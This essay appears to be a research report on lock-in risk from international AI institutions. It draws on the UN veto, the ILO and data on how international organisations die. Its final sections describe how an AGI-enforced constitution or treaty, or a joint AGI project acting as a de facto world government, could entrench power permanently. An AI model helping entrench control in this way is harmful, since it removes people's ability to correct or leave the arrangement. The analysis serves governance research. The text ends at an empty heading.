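# Lock-in risk from international institutions for advanced AI, and how to design against it

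## What lock-in means for an international AI body

An international body for advanced AI would be an organisation that several states create by agreement to set rules for advanced AI systems, check that developers follow them, or build such systems jointly. "Advanced AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and their expected successors. Lock-in risk is the danger that the founders of such a body make a bad choice that nobody can correct later.

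Suppose forty governments sign a charter within six months in response to a serious AI accident. The charter covers every AI system trained with more than a set amount of computing power, because computing power is a fair proxy for danger at the time. Any amendment needs the consent of every founding member. Three years later, developers can train dangerous systems with a tenth of the computing power, and most of those systems fall outside the charter. Nearly all members want a new threshold, but two founders host the companies that profit from the old one, and they refuse. The other members could start a second body, but they have already committed their inspectors and budgets to the existing one, and the two holdouts would have no reason to join a replacement, so the old threshold stays in force.

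No such body exists yet, but there is already pressure to move quickly. In September 2026, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, which asks UN members to explore creating an international institution for AI. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The United States and China had not signed at the launch, as The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* noted. Then the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The UN's technology envoy described that framework as neither a treaty nor a regulation, so it would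 not bind anyone by itself. A binding body could still come quickly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives this as a reason to work out good designs early, because some event might shift political sentiment and leaders would then move fast with whatever plan was available.

### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks, though definitions vary. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also requires that AGI do these tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise, but acknowledges that some people use the term for much less capable AI. The definition matters once a treaty clause depends on it, because somebody must then decide whether AGI has arrived. Forethought's draft treaty gives that job to an expert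 committee, if necessary.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. This technical sense is far narrower than President Trump's, who told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would call all AI "super intelligence". An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. Forethought imagines algorithmic efficiency, roughly the capability that developers get from a given amount of computing power, improving 100,000-fold within a year. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, the AI developer Anthropic pointed to internal evidence of models able to train their own successors when it wrote in 2026 that slowing global AI development would probably be good, if it were possible. During an intelligence explosion, the technology could change beyond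 recognition between two annual meetings of an international body.

The remaining terms come from the study of international relations. A regime is the set of principles, rules and decision procedures that states share in one area of their relations. Centralisation is the degree to which one international body governs a set of AI issues. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, treat it as a spectrum. They place trade, under the World Trade Organization (WTO), near the centralised end and environmental policy well towards the other. Fragmentation is a patchwork of bodies that work on the same issue but differ in scope, membership and rules. A regime complex is a set of three or more regimes that overlap on a common issue.

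AI governance is fragmented. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* lists the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies; a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics that 194 states adopted; a G7 process; a network of national AI safety institutes; and, since mid-2026, a China-led cooperation organisation with 38 members. In 2023 three founders of OpenAI suggested a single body for superintelligence, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. Less than a year later, Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) judged that the search for a single institution had faded and predicted a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions. But by September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was also comparing the institution he wanted to the IAEA, according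 to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Path dependence means that early choices make some later choices easier and others harder or impossible. Climate diplomacy is an example. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases worked through targets and timetables. Negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases largely adopted that approach, and Cihon and colleagues still find it in how most countries frame their pledges under the Paris Agreement. Nobody forced the later negotiators to copy the earlier ones, but using the existing template took less work than creating a new one.

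### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

Lock-in is stronger than the influence of an old template, though writers disagree about how to define it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill reviews the options and says the best definition he knows is the one Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give in *AGI and Lock-in*. Under their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and significantly less uncertain afterward, with far fewer possibilities that still have a non-trivial probability.

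Suppose the feature is which states control the strongest AI systems, and that the day before a treaty conference, informed observers give each of five arrangements a 20 per cent chance of prevailing in the long run. The day after, they give one arrangement 92 per cent and the other four 2 per cent each. Under the definition, the conference was a lock-in event for that feature. That does not necessarily make it bad, because the definition applies equally to a lasting ban on a terrible weapon and a lasting tyranny.

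MacAskill nevertheless finds the word "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state that society cannot leave. In some of the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course at any time but never want to. Lock-in could instead mean a state that will very probably persist, which is close to the definition by Stafforini and Vandermerwe that *What is lock-in?* quotes. But that definition depends on what counts as persisting. A loose standard includes cases that nobody would call lock-in, and a strict one excludes societies that keep changing within narrow limits. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid both problems, but their definition relies on two vague words, "notable" and "significantly". Since there is no clear threshold for what is significant, MacAskill concludes that lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence, and he prefers to call it that.

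His example of a changing but locked-in world is a contest between superpowers. Suppose somebody builds a superintelligence that reliably does what its makers intend, and either the United States or China then becomes the dominant power. The winner's system of government might change dramatically many times over the following centuries. Even so, the outcome of the contest would continue to affect what happens, and the futures that could have followed the other side's victory would be out of reach. An AI body could be locked in the same way. Its policies might change every year while the set of governments able to change them stayed fixed, so frequent amendments would be poor evidence that the body is open to change.

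MacAskill's term "persistent path-dependence" has three conditions: the effect could easily have failed to occur, it should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and it should predictably alter how good the future is. The second condition is far too demanding for a treaty drafter. A body that states could not reform for forty years would fail it, even though superintelligence might arrive in that time. The older term, "lock-in", is more practical here, provided one specifies the degree.

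### Three degrees of lock-in

*Costly reform* is the mildest degree. Members can still change the body, but only after long and difficult bargaining. Cihon and colleagues mention the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, which struggled in the 1990s to reform how it handles participation and makes rules. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports a wider complaint, which Guterres made to reporters in Barbados in November 2026, that the institutions of global governance correspond to the world of 1945 and need reform. States have put up with that mismatch for decades, but they may not have that long with AI, so a delay that would be tolerable in labour law could amount to failure.

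*Blocked succession*, in which the body's existence keeps states from founding something better, is worse. Cihon and colleagues warn that a central institution which survives without being effective "may become a blockade against better efforts", and that the public failure of a flagship AI body could make governments less willing to support later, better proposals. That is part of what they mean by "a fate worse than fragmentation". A body that is hard to reform doesn't always block succession, since states can bypass a rigid committee with a narrow remit by setting up another one. A body that amends its rules easily but claims the whole field may still leave no room for a rival. Some incumbents do give way to a successor. The postwar tariff agreement, GATT, and many regional and sectoral trade treaties eventually merged into the WTO, but that took decades, and Cihon and colleagues note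 that inaction prevailed for many of those years.

*Permanence* means that nobody could ever remove the body, whatever people later wanted. No past institution has been permanent, because rulers die, they cannot control the next generation's values, and outsiders eventually interfere. MacAskill argues that institutions that use AI systems to enforce their rules could escape these limits. This possibility is the main reason to take permanence literally.

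Under the definition above, an arrangement that is hard to reform makes the better outcomes less likely, and a permanent one rules them out. An arrangement that starts out hard to reform can also become permanent. MacAskill describes leaders who are secure for ten years, use that time to secure twenty more, and then use the twenty to gain another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the time to worry about permanence is early, when the arrangement still looks merely hard to change. His example concerns the leaders of a world government, and an ordinary treaty secretariat has far fewer ways to entrench itself. How far the worry applies to an international AI body depends on the powers its founders grant it.

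### Functional and procedural criteria

Design criteria, which scholars also call desiderata, are the properties that a proposed institution should have. They fall into two groups, functional and procedural. Functional criteria concern what the body does, can do and must not do. Under the leaders' call of September 2026, for example, the new institution should be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Procedural criteria concern who decides, by what rule, and how members can change the rules. For example, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends that a joint AGI project start under an interim agreement that commits its parties to negotiate a lasting one later.

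Lock-in makes procedural criteria especially important. Members can correct a poor choice of function if the amendment rule works, but they can replace a bad amendment rule only by following it. Public proposals tend to start with functions instead. The September call names three functions for the institution and leaves votes, amendment and expiry open. That is natural in a one-page appeal, but it postpones the decisions that are hardest to fix later.

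Even people who take lock-in seriously weigh it against other goals. Forethought ranks five criteria for an international AGI project in rough order of importance: political feasibility, at least a short monopoly on AGI development, a guarantee that no single country controls superintelligence, benefits for states outside the project, and avoiding the lock-in of major decisions "where possible". This order is defensible, since even a perfectly flexible project protects nobody if no government joins it. But it ranks a monopoly second, and a monopoly would leave dissatisfied states with no rival project to turn to.

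### Bodies that regulate and bodies that build

A regulating body sets or enforces rules for AI systems that companies and governments build, while a building body develops the AI itself. The comparison with the IAEA implies a regulating body, as does OpenAI's proposal, reported by Gizmodo, for an international organisation able to coordinate a slowdown of frontier development. Forethought considers a building body, an international AGI project that the governments of multiple countries sponsor and meaningfully oversee. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) favours the precedent of Intelsat, which states founded in the 1960s to establish and own a global communications satellite system. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of states could feasibly produce its own frontier models.

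The two kinds of body can fail in different ways. A regulator may work from outdated rules, like the charter with the wrong threshold, or suffer regulatory capture, in which the interests it is meant to regulate come to control it. Either failure can last a long time and do great damage. But others still control the AI systems and the power that comes with them, and a dissatisfied state can usually leave or defy the regulator.

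An international body that builds advanced AI would control the systems it builds. Forethought describes how such a project might become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. Somebody must decide what instructions and values the first AGI follows, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. If an intelligence explosion follows, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the project gains so large a lead that no outside power can check it. The rest of the world would then regain power only if the project chose to hand it back, and voting rules that the founders wrote for a research consortium would determine who governs everyone. An alliance of states might be harder to restrain than a single state, since it would have more military and economic power and could contain the whole supply chain for advanced chips.

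This argument rests on premises, not on a historical case. It assumes an intelligence explosion that is fast, sustained and concentrated in one project. Forethought calls its recommendations weakly held and lists, among other possibilities, a future in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. In that future, an international body that builds AI would look more like a large public company with unusual shareholders. It would still face dangers that a rule-making body largely avoids, such as power grabs from within and the theft of model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained AI system). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a centralised project of the kind a single government might run, calls for response plans for both.

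Some proposals combine the roles of regulator and developer. Under Forethought's plan, members would build AGI together and agree to stop training frontier models for AI research anywhere else. Such a body would regulate its competitors while being the only developer its members allow, so a mistake in its founding agreement would carry the risks of both roles. A treaty that only regulates AI could also become permanent. MacAskill points out that two countries could, in principle, bind their military and police AI systems to a shared treaty and verify that each had done so, without a joint project.

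## How the founding design of an international body becomes hard to change

Ordinary political forces can make a founding design hard to change long before any AI system enforces a treaty. Some make a body harder to leave as it grows. Others come from the rules themselves, which founders often write so that later governments cannot easily undo them.

### Increasing returns

A process has increasing returns when each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Chance events can commit the whole economy to one technology, even an inferior one, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may then fail to shift it.

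In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) brought the idea into political science and explained it with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance that the second is also red rises from one half to two thirds. The final mix could be nearly all red, nearly all black or anything in between. The first few draws strongly affect that mix, while the thousandth has almost no effect.

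Arthur traced increasing returns to four causes, and Pierson, following the economic historian Douglass North, argues that all four apply to institutions. An international AI inspectorate would probably have all of them. Set-up costs would be large, because members would have to train inspectors and negotiate access to data centres before the first inspection. The staff would learn on the job, so after ten years they would do the work far better than a new body's recruits. Each member would gain from the others' membership, since a single inspection could satisfy many national regulators. Governments that expected the inspectorate to last would write their own laws around it, which would help it to last.

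The economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that harmful lock-in is common. If people can see that one option is better in the long run, investors can profit by supporting it through its early losses. If nobody could have known better at the time, they saw little point in calling the outcome inefficient. Pierson accepts much of this for markets but replies that politics lacks these correctives. Nobody can patent a better treaty or raise venture capital for one, politicians face elections before most reforms pay off, and a public body's performance is hard to measure. The objection is still useful to treaty drafters, who cannot know which of their rules will turn out wrong but can be fairly sure that some will, and can plan for that.

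Pierson's argument applies less well to international bodies than to national ones. Much of it concerns laws that governments back with force, whereas states can usually leave an international organisation. Pierson also accepts that competition may explain more in international relations than in most of politics. But organisations that people are free to leave can also last. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's survey of very large American voluntary associations, most of which had at some point enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the survey's size threshold for at least five decades.

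### Why a better rival may attract no members

Suppose membership of an international body is worth one unit to a state for every member the body has, including that state. The incumbent body has 60 members, so membership is worth 60 to each of them. A rival body has no members yet but has a better charter, worth an extra 20 units to any state that joins. A state that moves alone gets 1 + 20 = 21 and gives up 60. If all 60 move together, each gets 60 + 20 = 80.

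| States that have moved | Value to each state in the rival | Value to each state still in the incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 59 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 41 | 61 | 19 |
| 60 | 80 | none left |

If *k* states move, each gets *k* + 20, which is more than the original 60 only when *k* is greater than 40. So at least 41 states must move together for the movers to benefit, even though all 60 states would be better off if everyone moved.

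The incumbent's age also matters. If the rival had appeared when the incumbent had only 20 members, a single state would have gained by switching, because its benefit would have been 21 instead of 20. A charter that would have won members immediately if proposed in the incumbent's second year might attract none in its tenth.

The 41 states do not all have to move on the same day. Once 20 have moved, the next state gets 40 units by staying and 41 by moving, so it moves, and every later state has a stronger reason to do the same. But when only those 20 have moved, they have just 40 units each, a third less than they started with, and must trust that others will follow. A treaty can remove this risk by taking effect only after 41 states have ratified it.

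Real members also differ in weight. Suppose five of the 60 states count for ten units each, perhaps because they host the leading AI developers. The incumbent is then worth 105 to each member. If those five refuse to move, the other 55 would get only 75 each even if they all left together.

### Sunk costs, vested interests and amendment rules

Members stay in an old institution because their past investment still brings benefits and a replacement would need new investment. Pierson thinks "sunk costs", a common term for this, is misleading, because in economics a sunk cost is money that nobody can recover, and a sensible government would ignore it. Suppose an inspectorate provides benefits worth 10 a year, and a better design would provide 13 but cost 30 to set up. The new design takes ten years to pay for itself, whatever the old one cost. A minister who faces an election in four years would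 spend 30 and gain only an extra 12 by then.

Rules also create groups with a stake in keeping them. Under an AI treaty, companies would hire compliance teams for a particular test, inspectors would build careers on administering it, and some governments would hold seats that a reform might take away. Pierson adds that people in authority can change the rules in their own favour, so a small early advantage may grow. For example, a few founding states might control the technical committee that decides which AI systems the treaty covers. They could exempt their own companies' systems, and the resulting profits would give them even more reason to keep control of the committee.

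Founders often make rules hard to change on purpose. They may fear that their opponents will take power later, and the surest way to stop them from altering an agency is to prevent anyone from altering it. Pierson quotes the political scientist Terry Moe, who observed that such designers create structures "that even they cannot control". Founders may also need rigid rules to make their promises believable. A government will admit foreign inspectors more readily if its rivals cannot rewrite the inspection rules the following year, and a charter that any majority could amend at any time might attract few members. The worst arrangement lets the states that benefit from a rule veto amendments to it, because they have the least reason to change it.

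### Crowding out rivals and copying old designs

A strong institution can discourage rule-making outside its own field. Cihon and colleagues describe a "chilling effect" around the WTO, in which environmental negotiators avoided putting trade measures in their treaties because they feared these would conflict with WTO rules.

A weak institution can also keep rivals out if states find its weakness convenient. In the 1990s some rich countries, including the United States and France, wanted the WTO to deal with labour standards. WTO ministers declared in 1996 that the subject belonged to the International Labour Organization (ILO). Baccaro and Mele (2012), in *Pathology of Path Dependency?*, report that many developing countries' representatives wanted to prevent a link between labour standards and market access, and had no wish to strengthen the ILO. Governments could likewise refer every unwelcome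 proposal to an AI body with a broad mandate and few powers.

Designs can also outlive the circumstances that suited them, because drafters copy them into new treaties. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, reused the Montreal Protocol's method of setting targets and timetables. The method's success with ozone-depleting gases, a fairly small group of industrial chemicals, was weak evidence that it would work for greenhouse gases, which come from energy use across the whole economy. Pierson's account of how people learn about politics suggests one reason for such copying. Once people settle on a picture of how a complex problem works, they tend to absorb the evidence that fits it and filter out the rest.

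Drafters can also learn from an old design while borrowing from it. The planners of the United Nations kept the League of Nations' general layout of a small council and a large assembly, but they thought the League had too many vetoes. They settled on five, compared with up to 15 in the League's Council and 58 in its Assembly (James, 2023, *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*).

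### The UN Charter and its veto

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France) can each veto any Council decision that is not procedural. Each can also block any change to the UN Charter, including a change to the veto.

Some kind of veto was probably unavoidable in 1945. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, in *Research note on the UN Charter*, argue that the US Congress would not have accepted a charter without one, and that the Soviet Union would then have needed the same right. Their note is based on only 20 hours of research, but James's longer history supports it, concluding that the UN could not have existed without at least three vetoes, for the Americans, the Soviets and the British.

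It was much less certain how many other countries would hold a veto, and which ones. France signalled before the San Francisco conference that it would not take a permanent seat, and US Secretary of State Edward Stettinius pressed its leaders to reconsider. Britain wanted France as a second European power, and the Americans wanted China as a counterweight in Asia. For a time President Roosevelt also proposed Brazil, which would have made six permanent members. Stalin would have preferred only two.

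The scope of the veto was also undecided. In December 1943 American officials proposed that a state should abstain from voting on any dispute in which it was involved. The Soviets refused, and at Yalta in February 1945 the three main Allies limited compulsory abstention to votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes. On 1 June, during the San Francisco conference, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, demanded a veto even over whether the Council could discuss an issue. Stalin dropped the demand after Harry Hopkins, an American envoy, raised it with him in Moscow on 6 June. Stettinius later wrote that the conference would otherwise have failed to create the UN. Australia's delegate, Herbert Vere Evatt, suggested that it should take three vetoes to defeat a motion, but the great powers refused. A committee approved the veto on 20 June by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

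Van der Merwe and Hadshar think that later habits mattered as much as the text of the UN Charter. Within a couple of years, the Soviet Union was using the veto on matters other than war and peace, and such obstruction became normal. They are unsure how avoidable this was, since the Cold War may have made it likely under almost any wording.

The UN Charter's amendment rule has made the veto very hard to change, although President Truman told the closing session of the UN's founding conference that the Charter had not been poured into a "fixed mold". Under Article 108, two thirds of the General Assembly must vote for an amendment. Two thirds of the member states, currently 129 of 193, must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any one permanent member can therefore block an amendment by refusing to ratify it, while it would take 65 of the other members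 to do the same.

Members have amended the UN Charter only a few times, and never in a way that reduced the veto. In 1963 they agreed to enlarge the Security Council from 11 seats to 15 and to raise the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine, changes that took effect in 1965. They also enlarged the Economic and Social Council, and enlarged it again in 1971. A further amendment raised the number of Security Council votes needed to call a review conference from seven to nine. The permanent members could accept a larger Security Council because each kept its veto.

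The founders had offered the UN Charter's critics a chance to reopen the bargain. Article 109 provides for a general conference to review the Charter, and it put the question of holding one on the General Assembly's agenda for 1955 if none had met by then. At that session, a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council could call the conference, a lower threshold than usual. Bellion-Jourdan (2026) recounts in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* that the Assembly agreed a conference was desirable but wanted to hold it under "auspicious international circumstances", and appointed a committee to choose the time and place. The committee repeatedly found that the time was not right and last met in September 1967. The conference has never been held, because Article 109 required members to consider a review but let them postpone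 it indefinitely.

Campaigners are trying to revive the idea. The Article 109 Coalition, which grew out of a 2024 meeting of civil society groups in Nairobi, launched formally in 2025 and was still building support among governments in June 2026. Calling a conference now takes two thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members, so no permanent member could veto it. But all five would have to ratify anything the conference recommended. Bellion-Jourdan, who takes no position on what a new Charter should contain, suggests reviving the dormant committee or starting afresh with an Assembly resolution, and aiming for consensus at each stage. He notes that some governments fear a review could leave them with something worse than the present Charter. Even an unpopular agreement could survive for this reason, because states that dislike one part of it may not want to put the rest at risk.

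Another group of reformers wants to bypass the amendment rule. In Democracy Without Borders' *How to circumvent the veto and establish a Second UN Charter*, Augusto Lopez-Claros and Andrew Strauss describe a plan in case a permanent member blocks reforms that most states support. The reforming states would found a new legal body, also called the United Nations, which would take over the old one's assets and treaty relationships. Their model is the adoption of the US Constitution. Amending the Articles of Confederation required the consent of all 13 states, so the delegates of 1787 wrote a new document that would take effect when nine had ratified it.

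This resembles the joint move in the example above, with ratification by a critical mass of states as the trigger. It also has the same weakness when some members matter more than others. A new UN without the United States, China and Russia would have much less power and money than the current one, and a majority of states might reasonably prefer the old one. Lopez-Claros and Strauss acknowledge that the powerful states might stay out at first, but they expect most to join eventually, as the hesitant American states did. However, the American states were much closer to one another in power than today's UN members are, and their existing union was visibly failing.

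Members have changed how the Security Council works without amending the UN Charter. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but in practice the Council does not count an abstention as a veto. China's seat passed from the government in Taiwan to the one in Beijing in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat in December 1991. Under the Uniting for Peace resolution, the General Assembly can recommend action when a veto keeps the Council from acting. These changes made a rigid charter more workable, but each permanent member can still block a binding decision.

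### The International Labour Organization

The ILO's history shows that an organisation can have effective vetoes even where its constitution grants none. Governments hold half the votes in its conference, and trade unions and employers' associations hold a quarter each. New labour treaties, called conventions, need a two-thirds majority. The rules therefore allow the conference to outvote either unions or employers, but Baccaro and Mele found that this happens only in exceptional circumstances.

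By the 1990s the system was producing conventions that few governments wanted. On average, fewer than 13 states had ratified a convention five years after the conference adopted it. Two successive directors-general, Michel Hansenne and Juan Somavia, concluded that the organisation had to change, and over about fifteen years they and their staff tried four reforms.

Hansenne's effort to replace some detailed rules with broad principles succeeded. In 1998 the conference adopted a declaration that committed all members to a few basic rights at work, such as freedom of association and a ban on child labour. Employers supported it because it created no new obligations. Some developing countries abstained because they feared the WTO might one day use it to restrict their trade.

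Hansenne also proposed a "social label" in 1997, which a state could have put on all its exports if it met basic labour standards and accepted inspections. Developing countries saw this as disguised protectionism, employers objected, and only the unions clearly supported it. The idea disappeared from the ILO's discussions after March 1999, apart from a project that inspected clothing factories in Cambodia.

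Somavia, who took over that year, wanted closer ties with other civil society groups, partly because many of the world's workers had no union to represent them. Unions and employers saw this as a threat to their own position. In 2002 they secured a resolution that reaffirmed the three-part structure and gave them a say over which outside groups the ILO worked with. Baccaro and Mele point out that they agreed completely on this, although they had recently struggled to agree on any substantive policy.

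The fourth reform was to measure how well countries treated their workers. ILO staff prepared an index that could have ranked countries, much as the UN's Human Development Index does. A conference of labour statisticians overwhelmingly opposed such a ranking in 2003, and employers were sceptical of the indicators in general. In 2008 the governing body allowed a set of indicators, but only to track each country's progress over time.

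Other scholars read this history differently. According to Baccaro and Mele, Laurence Helfer credits the ILO's leaders with renewing it, while Guy Standing blames its decline on strategic mistakes and poor management. Baccaro and Mele think both overstate how much freedom the leaders had. They acknowledge that one of them worked at the ILO for years and that this could bias them, but they support their account with the organisation's own records. The ILO also adopted the 1998 declaration, which shows that it could change when reform threatened few interests. Its top officials pushed for change and its members resisted, which doesn't fit the idea that international officials are the main obstacle to reform.

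An AI body could repeat this pattern if it gave today's leading developers a formal share of its votes. Their consent might help the body get started, but they could later resist admitting new companies, independent scientists or people harmed by AI systems.

### How often international organisations die, stagnate or adapt

The UN and the ILO are well-known survivors, so they may make international organisations seem more durable than they are. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, compiled a dataset of intergovernmental organisations created since 1815, running to 2015, and found that more than a third had died. Her later work put the figure at 39 per cent (218 of 561). These findings are hard to reconcile with the common assumption among scholars that such bodies nearly always last.

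An international body can also exist on paper after it has stopped working. After Germany withdrew from several European river commissions in November 1936, those for the Elbe, the Oder and the Danube never met again, though nobody officially dissolved them. *The Death of Major International Organizations* cites a 2018 study by the political scientist Julia Gray, who found that only half of international economic organisations were functioning. The rest were dead or what Gray calls "zombies", which carry on without functioning properly.

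Large organisations do much better than these averages. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, and reports that major bodies dissolve at considerably lower rates than minor ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also found that organisations with many, varied members were more likely to survive. This fits the coordination example, in which a larger membership makes leaving less attractive. It doesn't prove that a large membership helps organisations survive, since states may join the ones that already work well. A global AI body with most of the world's governments as members would belong to the group that rarely dies.

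The evidence on withdrawals also roughly fits the example. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that one in six withdrawals is followed by the organisation's death. They argue that a single departure is unlikely to cause it, because the remaining members can adapt or band together. Several departures are more dangerous, since they can remove much of the organisation's money and leadership. But when a region's dominant state leaves, the shock can also prompt the others to reform the organisation.

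No comparable figure exists for how many organisations adapt successfully. *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020) warns against judging them only by whether they exist or have formally revised their charters, because much of the change inside them is subtler. The Security Council has barely changed through charter amendments since 1945, but its members have reinterpreted its voting rule and transferred two permanent seats.

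These studies suggest that reform is often difficult, but that there is no precedent for a permanent institution. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that states often create a new organisation instead of reforming an old one, as one would expect if reform is difficult but replacement is usually possible. It is much harder to say how often an existing body blocks a better successor, because a dataset of organisations cannot include the ones that states never founded. A zombie organisation might be harmless if governments can ignore it, or its existence might be why they never created a better one.

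The historical averages are also only loosely relevant to AI, which changes much faster than trade or river navigation. Even an international AI body that lasted no longer than the average organisation could outlast the period in which its members could have corrected a serious mistake.

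## How advanced AI could make a bad design permanent

Institutions have always depended on people, so they could change when those people grew old, changed their minds or lost wars. Advanced AI could take over running, policing and defending an institution. The institution could then survive without the cooperation of the people it governs, and most of these events would no longer change it.

### Why past institutions eventually changed

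Totalitarian governments are a useful test because they tried so hard to prevent change. The economist Bryan Caplan points out on Econlib (2005) that the main ones did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to fairly normal lives and began moving the country towards a market economy. Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years before other states destroyed it.

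The Soviet and Chinese regimes changed under successors who wanted something different, while Nazi Germany fell to its rivals. Caplan thinks that a totalitarian state can last only if each generation of leaders hands power to loyal successors, and that freer countries make this harder. While they exist, the state must either expose its future leaders to outside influences, which weaken their faith in the system, or fall dangerously far behind. He concludes that the main technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and that the main political danger is movement towards world government.

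AI could solve the problem of succession in several ways. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate his personality closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. AI-driven medical research might also let human leaders live indefinitely. Leaders could also choose the preferences of the AI systems that would probably make up most of a future population. MacAskill expects the subjects of such a dictatorship to support it sincerely because they would be designed to, so the regime might not need to watch them.

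Rivals, mistakes and inventions have also brought governments down. A single dominant power would have no serious rivals. Several powers could hold their positions indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack, although MacAskill acknowledges that every period in which defence had the advantage has ended so far, because new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches. Better forecasting would help leaders avoid mistakes. New inventions would stop upsetting the political order if researchers had already discovered nearly everything.

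MacAskill therefore thinks that the constant change in human history is weak evidence that change will continue. A long period of change can end, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot. Whether politics will also settle depends on whether AI can remove so many causes of change at once.

### An AI-enforced constitution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made the detailed case that AGI could preserve an institution indefinitely. MacAskill's version for Forethought begins with a dominant power, which could be a country, a company, a coalition or a world government. It wants a particular constitution to last forever, and it takes four steps:

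1. It aligns an AGI to the text, so that the system understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to enforce the text. The AGI might run the country directly. Alternatively, every military and police AI could obey the constitution, stop anyone from building forces that do not, and refer unclear cases to the constitutional AGI.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
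4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check the systems that do the daily work. Those systems learn and change, and the original can judge whether they still have the goals they started with.

The fourth step differs most from human government. Judges today have to work out what the drafters of an old constitution meant, and each generation answers a little differently. MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them. The original would still have to rule on situations nobody had imagined when it was trained. Operators could reduce the risk of a strange ruling by running several copies, briefing each one differently and taking a majority vote.

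Using AI to enforce a charter's original meaning would remove flexibility that old charters rely on. An AI system that enforced the founders' understanding of the UN Charter might reject the Security Council's practice of not counting a permanent member's abstention as a veto. But it would also enforce the amendment clause, even against a powerful member that wanted to ignore a properly adopted change. An AI-enforced charter could therefore be easier to reform than the UN Charter if its amendment rule is good, but it might never change if the rule is bad.

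The first step requires solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Current methods are imperfect. If founders gave enforcement powers to an AGI they had failed to align, they might permanently establish rules that none of them had chosen.

The four steps also show only that such an institution is feasible. Somebody would still have to want it, and MacAskill thinks somebody probably would, because rulers have often tried to make their beliefs permanent. In the sixteenth century, for example, Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass. A ruler with AGI might be able to bind later generations, which neither queen could do.

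### An AI-enforced treaty between two states

Two states could bind all their military and police AI systems to a shared treaty in much the same way, even if neither dominated the world. MacAskill thinks each could in principle verify the other's compliance if interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, advances enough for inspectors to understand an AGI's weights clearly. The inspectors would also need to know that they had seen every system, because a single hidden drone army could make the treaty ineffective.

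Both states might have good reasons to sign. War and economic conflict destroy wealth that the two sides could have divided, and rivals often fail to reach a settlement because neither trusts the other's promises. A state's promise is much easier to trust when its own army would refuse to help break it. MacAskill expects some treaties of this kind to benefit both parties, though not necessarily ones that last forever.

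An AI-enforced treaty's main drawback is that it is much harder to leave. A government that withdraws from an ordinary treaty may lose trade or goodwill, but its soldiers and police still follow its orders. Under an AI-enforced treaty, the soldiers and police would follow the treaty instead. Two governments could still correct a bad clause if they had agreed that any joint decision would amend the treaty. But in the imaginary charter with 40 founders and an outdated computing threshold, the two holdouts could keep the threshold in force, and the other 38 governments could no longer disregard it.

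### Lock-in escape velocity

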